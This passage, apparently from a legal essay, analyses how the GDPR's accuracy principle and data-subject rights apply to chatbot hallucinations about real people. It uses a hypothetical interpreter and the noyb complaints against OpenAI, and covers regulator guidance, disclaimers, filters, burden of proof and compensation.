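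But each user received a particular answer, and four of the ten answers were false. A witness who changes his story has made several statements, each of which a court can check. Variation matters more for proving what was said, since Anna needs a copy of the answer, and for deciding whether the problem has gone away. Google's overviews about the publishers changed during the dispute, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. LG München I still saw a risk of repetition because, even on Google's account, nobody could rule out the old claims reappearing.

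### The accuracy paradox

Some harmful answers contain nothing false. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy when they deal with hallucination. They use the term "accuracy paradox" for the possibility that efforts to make models more accurate leave other harms unaddressed or make them worse.

They argue that as models make fewer mistakes, users check less, so the remaining mistakes do more damage. They also argue that answers can be "not inaccurate" but still mislead, for example by combining correct fragments, presenting one side's view as a consensus, or telling users what they want to hear. They think the GDPR is badly equipped for this because its accuracy principle suits records in which somebody can find and correct an error, whereas model output varies, depends on the prompt and is often not verifiably false. They fear that the principle will lead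 developers to work only on factual errors.

The argument fits some answers about Anna. If a user who has quarrelled with her asks whether she is difficult to work with, the chatbot might agree and cite two true anecdotes from a long and otherwise friendly career. A fact-checker would find no false sentence, but the user would come away with a worse and less accurate view of her. The same thing can happen when a search already contains an accusation. In the Munich publishers' case, Google's autocomplete had itself suggested the accusation to customers by offering the German word for "scam".

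The strongest reply is that the paper conflates two kinds of accuracy. A model's accuracy is its score on a set of test questions, and a high score is only weak evidence that any particular answer is correct. Accuracy in Article 5(1)(d) concerns particular data about a person and depends on what those data are for. A one-sided answer can fail that legal test even if every sentence in it is true, because its purpose is to tell the user what Anna is like. The right to have incomplete data completed supports this reading. A regulator who considered purpose and completeness could therefore deal with part of what Li and colleagues consider beyond the principle's reach.

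The argument about trust also depends on error and detection rates that the paper does not supply. If a model is wrong in 10% of its answers and users detect half of the errors, they believe 5 false answers in every 100. If the error rate falls to 1% and users stop checking altogether, they believe only 1 in 100. Greater accuracy leads users to believe more false answers only if the drop in checking outweighs the drop in errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8% while users go from detecting half of the errors to detecting a quarter, they believe 6 false answers in 100 instead of 5. This could happen, but it is a reason to tell users about the remaining errors rather than to tolerate more of them. Li and colleagues do not suggest tolerating more errors, and they call accuracy "necessary, but insufficient".

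Many of the harms Li and colleagues describe, such as a narrower range of political views or a loss of writing skills, also do not concern an identifiable person, and Article 5(1)(d) was never meant to prevent them. For named people, their argument still applies to emphasis. A biography of Anna could spend four paragraphs on a dispute with a neighbour and one on her career without a false or missing fact. To challenge it, she would have to rely on the separate principle in Article 5(1)(a) that processing must be fair. Li and colleagues consider fairness too ambiguous for effective regulation, and there is little case law to show otherwise. Their objection does not weaken her claim over the invented conviction, which is false by any definition of accuracy.

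## How accurate generated text must be and whether a warning is enough

Article 5(1)(d) opens by requiring that personal data be accurate. Taken literally, those words mean that a company breaches the accuracy principle every time its model produces a false statement about somebody. The provision also refers to purpose and reasonable steps, and someone who reads it as a whole would ask what the text was for and what the company could reasonably have done before finding a breach.

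Regulators mostly read the accuracy principle as a whole. According to the ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a UK consultation paper from April 2024, the principle does not require a model to be right every time. How much an error matters depends on the purpose for which the data is used, as it did for the exam answers in *Nowak*.

### The same false date in two products

Suppose two products run on the same language model, and both produce the same false date of birth for Anna, 3 May 1984. One is a writing tool. A novelist asks it to invent a character named after her friend Anna, and it makes up the birthday. The other is a people-search tool, which letting agents use to check rental applicants.

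In the writing tool, the date only has to suit the character. Nobody will use it to work out Anna's age, so even if the date counts as personal data, it is hard to call it inaccurate for its purpose. The company needs to do little more than make clear that the tool invents things. The ICO takes the same view in its example of a tool that suggests video game storylines, where the output may attach invented facts to real people.

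In the people-search tool, the date is used only to tell the agent when Anna was born. If it is wrong, the agent may think she lied on her application, or confuse her with another Anna Berg who owes rent. The company therefore has to check the date against a source or leave the field empty. The ICO gives a comparable example of a tool that summarises customer complaints, where the summaries must contain correct information about the customer.

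A general chatbot does both jobs through one text box. Its developer could argue that the purpose is to produce plausible text, so a plausible but wrong date is accurate enough. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) gives this argument some support. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* explains that the taskforce described the purpose of the processing as training ChatGPT, not necessarily as providing accurate information.

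That description makes sense for training data, because a model can learn how biographical sentences work as well from a web page with the wrong birthday as from one with the right one. It makes much less sense for an answer to someone who asks when Anna was born. The taskforce observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs, including information about individuals, as factually accurate, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

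The accuracy principle would hardly restrict chatbots if their purpose were to produce plausible text, because most fabrications are plausible. The argument also conflicts with OpenAI's response to the Holmen complaint. OpenAI said it had since added web search to improve accuracy, which would be unnecessary if users only wanted plausible text. The ICO looks at how people use a model as well as what its developer intended. The more people rely on it for information rather than inspiration, the more accuracy should matter in its design and testing.

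It makes more sense to take the purpose from the user's request. A user who types "Who is Anna Berg?" wants information, and so does one who types "Write a short profile of Anna Berg for our conference programme", although that is a writing task. A chatbot will sometimes get the purpose wrong, but its developer can make factual answers the default and allow invented details about real people only when the user clearly asks for them.

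### The taskforce and the UK consultation

The ChatGPT taskforce expected companies to tell users explicitly that generated text may be biased or made up, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. It thought such measures helped users avoid misinterpreting the output but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). According to the law firm Ashurst, the authorities also expected technical measures to prevent or correct inaccurate output.

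The taskforce's report is the clearest statement by EU regulators that a warning is not enough, but it has limited legal weight. According to a news agency story on ThePrint, the national investigations were still running and the findings were only a "common denominator" among the authorities. The taskforce also set no error rate or other threshold, so a company that had done more than warn its users could not tell from the report whether it had done enough.

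The ICO's consultation paper gives communication a larger role. If a model is not accurate enough for factual uses, the ICO expects the developer to stop customers from using it that way, for example through contract terms or by analysing how they use it. For consumer products, the ICO suggests that companies provide clear information about reliability, label the output, and show confidence scores, which they could base on a comparison with reliable sources.

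The ICO also wants companies to research whether users understand the information and act on it. This demands more than displaying a warning. If the research showed that most people who ask about a named person believe the answer, the warning would have failed, and the company would have to restrict that use or make the answers more accurate.

The ICO reported the outcome in *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* and kept its position largely unchanged. Of the nine respondents who used its survey, four agreed with its analysis and four were unsure. A large developer objected that nobody can verify all the personal data in a training set. The ICO accepted that there are limits, and that accurate training data will not stop a model from hallucinating, but thought the margin of error could be reduced.

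Respondents from the creative industries doubted that creative tools should get more freedom, because such tools can misrepresent real artists. A law firm replied that creative content is not presented as factual. Another law firm worried that developers would have less reason to invest in accuracy if disclaimers alone were enough. The ICO did not answer that objection directly and said it had received little evidence on whether any of the technical measures work.

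The UK approach gives companies more room to comply by labelling their products than the taskforce's does. A company that clearly presents its product as unreliable about people, and makes sure that users treat it that way, may not need to make it more accurate. That is realistic for the novelist's writing tool but difficult for a general chatbot, because so many people use it to look things up.

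### The guidance of 2025 and 2026

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) took a stricter line in October 2025, when it revised its guidance for the EU's own institutions. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) requires them to ensure accuracy at every stage and to control a system's output, including the model's inferences, through regular monitoring and human oversight. If they cannot maintain accuracy, they should reconsider using the system. The guidance does not bind OpenAI, but it is based on a regulation with an accuracy rule very similar to the GDPR's.

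In one of the EDPS's examples, an institution uses a model to summarise job applicants' CVs, and a staff member checks every summary against the documents. In another, an institution decides not to use a system that scores applicants, at least until its measured precision improves and the risk of bias is gone. No company could check every answer of a public chatbot by hand. But a company could follow the second example without withdrawing the whole product, by having the chatbot decline the kinds of question it often gets wrong.

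The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in draft on 7 July 2026, mainly concern the collection of training data. Paragraphs 39 to 42 deal with accuracy, and paragraph 40 extends the principle to output. Under that paragraph, developers should consider the final result of training to minimise the risk of incorrect output. If they expect a model to produce personal data once it is on the market, the model should comply with the accuracy principle. A developer could hardly avoid this by arguing that its only purpose was to train a model.

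The EDPB recommends that developers collect data from reliable sources such as official registers, record the date of collection, and check random samples before training. It adds that smaller amounts of personal data are easier to keep accurate. These measures would reduce the errors that models repeat from web pages. They probably would not have helped Holmen, because there is no sign that any web page called him a murderer. A model trained on less data about people may even fabricate more, unless it also learns to decline to answer.

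Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the draft because the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to the limits it admits, such as the difficulty of making a model unlearn something. The accuracy paragraphs partly deserve this criticism. The EDPB concedes that it may be impossible to ensure the accuracy of data from unreliable sources, and it asks developers to follow its advice on training data only "to the greatest extent possible". But its requirement that the model comply has no such qualification.

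The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB appears not to have published a final version by early December. Its consultation page still lists only the first version, and Pliauškaitė mentions no final text in her review of November's developments in EU digital law in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which has to decide both noyb complaints, has given little indication of how it will rule. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) presents the Commission's lessons from five years of supervising AI products. Its observations on AI have separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

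### Whether a strict reading would make language models unlawful

If every false statement about a person were a breach, it would be hard to see how anyone could lawfully offer a chatbot in the EU. Barczentewicz attributes an argument of this kind to some privacy activists and sets it out in five steps:

1. Users can get language models to produce false statements about identifiable people.
2. At least some of these statements breach the accuracy principle.
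3. A provider can therefore operate lawfully in the EU only if it makes such statements technically impossible.
4. Nobody can currently do that.
5. Language models are therefore illegal under the GDPR.

Barczentewicz accepts that a false statement can involve a breach, but only if the provider failed to take proportionate measures within its powers and capabilities. He points out that even the rights to privacy and data protection, which the GDPR protects, are not absolute. On this reading, step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a provider that takes such measures complies even if some errors remain. This is a good answer, because every large customer database also contains errors and nobody concludes that such databases are illegal.

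noyb's published position is narrower than the five steps. One of its lawyers said in 2024 that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". noyb accepted that false information might be tolerable when a student uses ChatGPT for homework. A chatbot that wrote code and refused to describe people would meet this demand, so noyb is objecting to one use of language models and not to the technology. Taken literally, though, the demand would still be severe. No chatbot is always right about people, so none could even tell a user who the president of France is.

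Barczentewicz thinks the answer also depends on what language models are good for. If people value them for creative surprises, their output is arguably not meant to be true or false, and the accuracy principle may not apply to it directly. But further restrictions, such as excluding some websites from training or showing more prominent warnings, might then be proportionate. If people value models for finding information, he thinks such restrictions would probably be disproportionate, because the CJEU was flexible towards search engines for the same reason. He prefers to treat models as information tools and compares them with search engines in 1998, which strict rules might have held back.

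Barczentewicz is right that informing people is a valuable purpose, but that purpose also raises the standard of accuracy, as the two products with Anna's birthday show. A developer can't claim the legal benefits of an information tool and also the tolerance that a story generator gets. Language models also differ from search engines, which do not write the pages they link to. The comparison with search engines in 1998 gets weaker every year. Barczentewicz notes that search technology was already mature when the CJEU ruled on it in 2014, and ChatGPT has been available since November 2022.

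### What a disclaimer can do

ChatGPT shows users a notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. noyb argues that no company can use a disclaimer to bypass its duty of accuracy, and its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli responded that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". If there is a breach, noyb is clearly right, because Article 5 does not let a controller opt out by giving notice, and the person harmed by a false answer has often never seen the notice. Holmen saw the answer about him because he asked for it himself, but Anna would learn of hers only if a user told her.

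A disclaimer could still matter when a regulator decides whether there has been a breach at all. The company might offer it as evidence that the text was not meant to inform, or as one of the reasonable steps the accuracy principle requires. A general notice is weak evidence of purpose because it accompanies true and false answers alike, and "Anna Berg has a 2019 conviction for fraud" is still a factual claim when the notice appears beside it.

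A warning that output may be wrong does little to meet the GDPR's requirement to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Users cannot tell from the warning which claims in a biography are false, and the advice to check is hard to follow because an ordinary user usually has no access to a stranger's criminal record. OpenAI's warnings helped it in the Georgia defamation case because the court asked what one sceptical reader could reasonably believe. The accuracy principle concerns whether the data are correct for their purpose, which does not depend on whether a reader believes them.

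A warning about a particular claim can do more than a general one. Suppose the chatbot answers, "I found no source for Anna Berg's date of birth, but she graduated in 2008, so she was probably born around 1986." If she did graduate then, this is an honestly labelled inference, and the user knows how far to trust it. A similar warning would not make an unsupported claim about a fraud conviction acceptable. "I found no source for this, but she may have a conviction for fraud" still casts suspicion on her for no reason, so the chatbot should leave the claim out.

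### Reasonable steps now that models can search and decline

What counts as reasonable changes with the technology. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires controllers to put the GDPR's principles into practice through measures that take account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. Companies can now prevent many false claims about people by giving chatbots web search and training them to decline some questions, so a company whose chatbot still answers questions about private citizens from memory needs a good explanation.

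A provider would need a very good explanation for letting a chatbot guess someone's date of birth. If the chatbot finds no reliable source, it can say that it does not know, and the user loses only a guess that was almost certainly wrong. noyb made this point in its complaint on behalf of Max Schrems.

Article 25 also justifies more effort to prevent a false accusation of crime than a wrong birthday, because the risk is greater. A company could require its chatbot to retrieve a page reporting a crime, and show the user that page, before attributing the crime to a named person. This would probably have stopped the story about Holmen, but it might not have protected Bernklau, because real articles connected his name with real crimes. For cases like his, the system would also have to check that the page names the person as the perpetrator and not as the reporter.

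Blocking every mention of a name, as happened with "David Mayer", is harder to justify as a general measure because it suppresses much more than false statements.

In Holmen's case, the DPC would have to consider what OpenAI could have done at the time ChatGPT gave the answer. OpenAI can argue that it introduced web search when the feature was ready. But ChatGPT did not need web search to say that it had no information about Holmen, so the more important question is whether OpenAI could have trained it by then to do so reliably.

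### Developers, deployers and users

The GDPR imposes the duty of accuracy on the controller. The EDPS warns that the industry's terms "developer" and "deployer" do not correspond to the legal roles, so a regulator has to ask who decides the purpose and means of each operation. The answer is fairly simple for ChatGPT if one ignores the division between OpenAI's own companies, because OpenAI trains the model, runs it and offers the product to the public.

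If a separate company built the people-search tool on a developer's model, that company is a controller for the answers about Anna, because it chose to use the model for checking applicants and decides whether to connect the model to a web search. The developer is normally a controller for the training, but it may be only a processor when it runs the model on the search company's behalf. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions and is not itself answerable under Article 5(2).

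The search company can't retrain the model, but it can add sources, instruct the model to leave gaps, filter its output or choose another supplier. The EDPS expects institutions that buy such systems to get contractual assurances and documentation about accuracy. Deployers also risk enforcement if they fail to assess whether a developer processed personal data unlawfully to build the model, according to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping*.

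In the UK consultation, developers argued that deployers and end users were chiefly responsible for accurate output because they alone define the purpose. A respondent from the financial sector replied that developers remain primarily accountable for quality, even if they can't foresee every use. The developers' argument is somewhat persuasive when a customer uses a model in a way they didn't foresee, but it fails for their own chatbots, because they set the purpose. The ICO holds that if inaccurate training data contribute to false output with consequences for people, both developer and deployer have probably failed to comply with the accuracy principle.

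Each company should answer for what it can change. Only the developer can train the model to decline instead of guessing. The deployer is better placed to supply documents, limit the questions and learn how its customers use the answers. The EDPB's draft divides responsibility for training data similarly. Under it, a company that collects data from websites and a company that trains a model on that data are in principle each responsible for their own processing, unless they decide the purposes and means together.

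The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so a user who asks about a neighbour out of curiosity normally owes no duty of accuracy. In *Lindqvist* (2003), however, the CJEU held that the same exemption in the earlier directive did not cover publishing information about people on a website open to everyone. A user who posts Anna's supposed conviction on a public page is therefore likely to be a controller for that post. He should at least look for a source before accusing her, although a journalist may have exemptions under Article 85.

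The company remains responsible for the original answer even when the user also has a duty. According to Silicon Republic, the ChatGPT taskforce considered that a company may not use its terms and conditions to pass responsibility for GDPR compliance to individuals. A notice telling users to check important information should not shift that responsibility either.

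## Which legal remedies follow

Anna Berg, the court interpreter, could use different GDPR rights against different statements the chatbot made about her. The table pairs each kind of statement with the right that fits it best, assuming she has found out about the statement and has a copy.

| Statement | Best-fitting right | What Anna has to show | What the company would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
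| Wrong date of birth | Rectification (Article 16) | Her real date of birth | Give the right date or none |
| Invented fraud conviction | Erasure (Article 17) | That she has no such conviction | Delete saved copies and stop the chatbot from repeating the claim |
| True account of the fraud at her old firm that omits her part in exposing it | Supplementary statement (Article 16) | That she reported the fraud | Add that fact whenever the chatbot mentions the case |
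| "Untrustworthy" | Objection (Article 21) | Reasons relating to her own situation | Stop, unless it has compelling grounds to continue |
| "Likely to default on a loan" | Objection or supplementary statement | Her situation, or facts that the prediction overlooks | Stop, or add those facts |
| Any factual claim that she disputes | Restriction (Article 18) | Only that she disputes it | Leave the claim unused while it checks |

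Article 21 lets people object to processing that a company bases on its legitimate interests. Anna has no contract with the chatbot company and has not given consent, so the company will probably have to rely on legitimate interests for answers about her. Once she objects, it must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. She does not have to prove that anything is false, so the right is useful against a verdict such as "untrustworthy". If the company has no overriding grounds, she can also demand erasure. Custers and Vrabec conclude that the right to object also covers inferred data and profiles. However, Anna cannot use an objection to have a description of her replaced with a fairer one, only to have it removed.

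For a chatbot, restriction under Article 18 would mean temporarily blocking the claim and keeping the saved conversation out of training. Custers and Vrabec think people will find restriction hard to obtain for predictions, because they cannot judge whether a prediction is accurate. Anna does not have this difficulty, because she knows whether a court has convicted her. If the company deletes the conversation, she may lose the only proof of what a user read about her. Article 18 also lets her ask the company to keep data she needs for a legal claim, so if she plans to sue, she should ask for erasure only afterwards.

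A supplementary statement works in a paper file because the reader sees it beside the entry. A chatbot has no file on Anna, so the company would have to give the model her statement whenever a user asks about her, for instance by having the software retrieve it. Häuselmann and Custers find it unclear what a controller must do with such a statement. If storing it were enough, the right would be useless against a chatbot, because no user would see the statement.

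### Correcting a date and correcting an invented crime

Rectification replaces a false value with a true one. The company would rectify Anna's date of birth by replacing 3 May 1984 with 12 September 1986. There is no true value to replace the conviction with, because there was no trial and so no correct year or offence.

The only accurate replacement for the false statement would be a denial. A biography stating that Anna Berg has no conviction for fraud would be true, but readers would wonder why it mentioned fraud at all. Holmen told noyb that some people think "there is no smoke without fire", and a denial encourages that suspicion. The company would also have to keep the denial up to date. Article 10 of the GDPR allows the processing of data on criminal convictions only under official control or where the law specifically authorises it, so a company that collected criminal record certificates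 to support its denials could well breach that rule.

Correcting the date would give the company personal data it did not have before. Until Anna's request, it had only a model that generated a false birthday. Afterwards it would hold the real one and probably a copy of her identity card. This matters little for Schrems, a public figure, but for a private person the correction would replace a harmless false date with a real one that an identity thief could use. Article 5(1)(c) requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary, and having the chatbot answer "I don't know" when asked for Anna's birthday would remove the error without anyone supplying the date. That seems the better default for private people, although Article 16 gives Anna a good argument if she prefers the correct date.

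Erasure fits the invented conviction better than rectification, but it can remove only text that already exists. Custers and Vrabec warn that software can infer erased data again. They describe a municipality that deletes an entry by hand and finds it restored the next day, because a central database updates the local one every night. A chatbot can generate the same sentence again without a second database.

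Anna needs a duty not to generate the claim. The accuracy principle and the Article 25 requirement of data protection by design together support such a duty, and a regulator can enforce it. It is less certain that she can enforce it herself. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), the CJEU held that people who do not request erasure have no right under the GDPR to a court order against future unlawful processing, but that national law may give them one. German law provides this right for attacks on a person's reputation, and Campact used it against xAI.

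A duty not to repeat one sentence about Anna would not stop the chatbot from making a different claim, such as that she had embezzled money. A ban on her name would block all information about her career. A general rule that the chatbot needs a source before it attributes a crime to anyone avoids both problems. The company would also not need to keep a list of complainants and the crimes its model invented for them, which would itself be sensitive.

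Article 19 requires a controller that corrects or erases data to inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty suits chatbots well, because the recipients of a hallucination are the users who read it, and a company that still has the conversation usually knows which account it belongs to. The company could tell those users that the conviction was false. Anna might not want this, since the message would remind them of the accusation, but if someone's landlord has read the answer, telling the landlord it was false could help that person more than erasure would.

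### What the person has to prove

Häuselmann and Custers point out that the burden of proof depends on the provision. The controller must prove that it complies with the principles in Article 5, but a person who invokes the right to rectification must prove their own case. noyb alleged only a breach of Article 5(1)(d) on Holmen's behalf, so the burden of proof falls on the controller.

Under Häuselmann and Custers's standard of objective verifiability, rectification requires objectively verifiable evidence that the new data are accurate. They acknowledge that the court decisions supporting this standard all concerned checkable facts, such as a date of birth in a passport, and that inferred data may be different.

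The verifiability problem is the difficulty of proving that existing data are wrong. Anna faces this problem with the prediction about her loan, which a company can refuse to change however doubtful it is.

The objectivity problem is the difficulty of proving that the replacement is right. Suppose software infers from a woman's face that she was angry, and she says she wasn't. Only she knows, but Häuselmann and Custers think her word would not be sufficient proof. Yet the software may be less trustworthy than she is. In one study they cite, eight commercial programs for recognising emotions in faces were only 48% to 62% accurate.

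In practice, people cannot correct data they do not know about, and companies often treat inferences as trade secrets even when someone asks for access to them.

If the chatbot hallucinates a date of birth, a birth certificate settles the first two problems. The invented conviction is harder, because Anna has to prove that she was never convicted. A criminal record certificate may cover only one country, and the standard German certificate leaves out many minor first convictions. It helps her if the chatbot names a court and a year, because that court can confirm that it never tried her. If the chatbot only mentions "past accusations of fraud", she would have to show that nobody ever accused her.

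Häuselmann and Custers's standard also requires evidence about the new data, but when the crime is fabricated, there are no new data. Read literally, the standard would leave the victim of a complete invention worse off than someone whose name was misspelled. The sensible reading is that Anna only has to show that the claim is false.

Lack of awareness is the most serious of the three problems for hallucinations. Custers and Vrabec mention *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, an American case in which a man learned only when he tried to buy a car that a credit agency had flagged him as a possible terrorist. He could have asked to see his file, but the false answer about Anna is in a stranger's conversation and did not exist until the stranger asked.

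Anna could request a copy of her data, which under CJEU case law includes data the controller generated. But the company would have to search other people's conversations for her name, and it may withhold anything that would reveal who had asked about her. She could ask the chatbot herself, but its answer may differ from the one the stranger received. Article 14 requires controllers to inform people about personal data that was not obtained from them. Häuselmann and Custers also discuss *Másdi* (2024), in which the CJEU applied this article to data that a controller had generated itself. In theory, a chatbot company might therefore have to tell Anna what it had generated about her, but the article has an exception for disproportionate effort, and the company seldom has her address.

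Häuselmann and Custers suggest adding a paragraph to Article 16 that would reverse the burden of proof for data inferred by automated means. If someone contested such data, the company would have to correct them as requested or stop using them, unless it showed that its own interests prevailed. This would work well for fabrications, since no company has an interest in keeping an invented conviction. It would be riskier for true statements about powerful people. A politician could contest an accurate report of a bribery case, and a company might delete it to avoid trouble. Häuselmann and Custers include the company's interests in the test but do not mention the public's. Their proposal also would not help Anna find out about a claim, which she has to do before she can contest it.

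### Evidence after *Deldits*

The CJEU dealt with evidence for rectification in *Deldits*, the case about a refugee's recorded gender. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary had granted the man asylum in 2014 based on medical certificates that gave his gender identity as male. When he relied on the same certificates in 2022 to have his gender entry corrected, the authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

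The CJEU held that an authority may demand "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required" to show that the data are inaccurate, but never proof of surgery. Requiring such proof undermines the essence of the rights to physical integrity and private life, and it is unnecessary because a medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, can be enough.

Two features of the ruling help people with complaints about chatbots. The operative part, as reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), calls for evidence that the existing data are inaccurate but does not mention evidence for a replacement. It therefore suits complaints about fabricated crimes better than the standard of objective verifiability does. The court also accepted a psychiatric diagnosis, which depends largely on what the patient tells the doctor. This suggests that facts known mainly to the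 person concerned can be proved, and it makes the objectivity problem look smaller than it did in 2024.

For Anna, "reasonably" should mean a certificate from the country where she lives, not from every country she has visited. The ruling probably matters for private companies too, because Article 16 does not distinguish between public and private controllers, and the limit on evidence resembles the one the court had already set for Google in *TU and RE*. A company could make the weaker argument that the ruling has little bearing on private companies, because the court was dealing with a public register and a fundamental part of a person's identity.

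The court also held that Hungary could not limit the right to rectification because it lacked a national procedure for recognising transgender identity. This does not necessarily prevent a company from relying on the lack of a tool for correcting its model, because the company may face a problem that nobody has solved, whereas a state can always pass a law.

Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has since shown how a controller can avoid rectifying data despite *Deldits*. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) describes the case of a transgender woman who asked the authorities to change "male" to "female" in the national address register. The Kúria refused, reasoning that "male" was accurate because the address register copies this entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth. It added that Article 16 does not oblige an authority to give an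 existing category a new meaning. Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer, objects that the address register exists to identify people in the present and that the court treated a database's design as a legal rule.

A chatbot company could similarly argue that its answers record what the model predicts, not what is true of Anna. Every hallucination would then be an accurate record. Szabó's objection applies here too, because accuracy depends on what people use the data for, and a controller should not be able to make errors count as accurate by redefining what the data records.

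### Whether a filter is enough

OpenAI offered to block answers about Schrems instead of correcting his date of birth, and noyb rejects such filters as a remedy. It argues that the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to shared data, so a company may not keep processing false information while hiding it from users.

A company could reply that the answer is the only processing that matters to Anna. A false date that no user can obtain does not mislead anyone. Accuracy also depends on the purpose of the processing, and a blocked date no longer serves any purpose.

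Who is right depends largely on whether the model holds personal data. The Hamburg authority's view is that the weights contain none. On that view, noyb's argument about internal data applies only to saved conversations, and the company would comply by deleting those and blocking the claim. If the weights hold the false date, as Nolte and colleagues think they could, the company is still storing it, and storage counts as processing under the GDPR. Replying that the stored date serves no purpose would then weaken the company's case, because it should delete personal data that serve no purpose.

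A filter is therefore easier to defend in Holmen's case than in Schrems's. The murder story probably was never in the weights, so if ChatGPT no longer produces it and OpenAI has deleted the saved copies, there may be no inaccurate data left. noyb objects that Holmen cannot be sure of this unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. That is true, but Article 5(1)(d) requires every reasonable step, and retraining a large model to remove a story it may not contain is hardly reasonable. If a model instead reproduces a wrong date every time, the company should at least try to correct the model or explain why it can't.

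A filter has to cover every route to the output, regardless of what the weights contain. If it works only in the company's own app, the model may still generate the same inaccurate data in other companies' products. A filter also cannot correct a false statement. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and blocking everything about him is at best a crude form of erasure.

*Correcting Wrong (AI) Data*, the programme of a CPDP panel that Häuselmann moderated, lists as an open question whether technical impossibility excuses a controller from rectifying data. The text of the GDPR suggests that it does not, because Articles 14 and 19 make exceptions for impossibility and disproportionate effort, but Article 16, the right to rectification, has no such exception. The omission looks deliberate. Even if a company cannot correct a statement, it can still stop making it. The Garante took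 that approach in 2023 when it required OpenAI to erase data that it could not correct.

### Orders from a regulator

Under Article 58, a regulator can order a company to grant a person's request, to correct or erase data, or to bring its processing into line with the GDPR in a specified way and by a specified date. The regulator can also limit or ban processing. In a 2024 case about a Hungarian municipality, the CJEU held that a regulator may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked for it. A regulator's orders can therefore protect people who don't know what a chatbot has told others about them.

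A recent Belgian decision shows what such an order can look like. According to the Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the Belgian regulator gave the maker of an app for personalised chatbots four months to bring its use of sensitive conversations for training into compliance, or pay 1,000 euros a day after that for each of two breaches. The case was about consent and transparency, not accuracy, and the company can appeal.

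The same form would suit hallucinations. The Irish regulator could give OpenAI a few months to ensure that ChatGPT does not attribute crimes to private people without a source, and let the company choose how. The regulator could then check the result by asking ChatGPT about a sample of people. This approach would protect more people than granting noyb's request that OpenAI fine-tune its model to be accurate about Holmen, and it would not require new data about him.

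Neither complainant can be sure of such an order. The CJEU held in 2024 that a regulator that finds a breach need not impose a fine or use another corrective power unless this is necessary to remedy the problem. Complaints can also end in a settlement. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) documents a complaint against OpenAI Ireland that someone lodged with the Dutch authority and withdrew in May 2025 after an agreement. A settlement may satisfy the complainant but does not establish what the law requires of other chatbots.

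If the regulator rejects a complaint, the complainant can go to court. The European Law Blog (2024) explains that courts must fully review a regulator's binding decisions, and that the CJEU has rejected some regulators' view that a complaint is a mere petition. Under Article 60, the authority that received a complaint issues the decision rejecting it, so Schrems could challenge a rejection in Austria even though the Irish regulator handled the case.

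### Compensation when hardly anyone saw the answer

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for material and non-material damage. They can claim it in the courts of the country where they live, without waiting for a regulator. They need to show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two.

The CJEU set out these conditions in May 2023 in a case that partly resembles Holmen's. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to infer which party people were likely to favour, and it labelled one man as having a strong affinity with a party he rejected. It never shared the label with anyone. He claimed 1,000 euros because the label had upset and humiliated him. The court held that a breach alone does not give a right to compensation, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. It did not require disclosure to a third party.

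After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court accepted in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage. In a June 2024 case about tax documents sent to an old address, it added that people need not prove that a stranger read the documents, provided they prove their fear and its negative consequences. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough. When a shop in Germany gave a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour, the court held that there was no damage if that person had not learned what they contained.

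Holmen could argue that he feared ChatGPT would give others the same answer. This is convincing for the period before the update, since the model had already produced the story once. OpenAI would answer that no other user is known to have seen it. But the shop got its papers back, whereas ChatGPT could still repeat the accusation. His fear is harder to call well founded after ChatGPT began to search the web and stopped producing the story. He also could not easily claim for the publicity that followed his complaint, because he chose to make the answer public.

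A person can have a claim for damages even if only one reader saw the false statement. In *Quirin Privatbank*, a bank employee mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The CJEU held that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can be non-material damage if the claimant proves that he had them and that the breach caused them. If one letting agent asks a chatbot about Anna, reads about the conviction and turns her down, she has a good claim. She would need a copy of the answer and some evidence of the agent's reason, such as an email. The cost of a more expensive flat would be material damage, which is easier to prove than distress.

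US law gives weaker remedies to people whose false records nobody has read. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court let only 1,853 of 8,185 people claim damages for false terrorist alerts in their files, because the credit agency had not sent the other people's files to any business.

A European claimant still has to establish the breach. Lexxion, a legal publisher, notes that in the Bulgarian case the CJEU did not treat the leak alone as proof of inadequate security measures. A chatbot company could argue by analogy that one false answer does not prove a failure to take reasonable steps. But the court also held that the controller must prove its measures were adequate, so the company would have to show how it trained and tested the chatbot.

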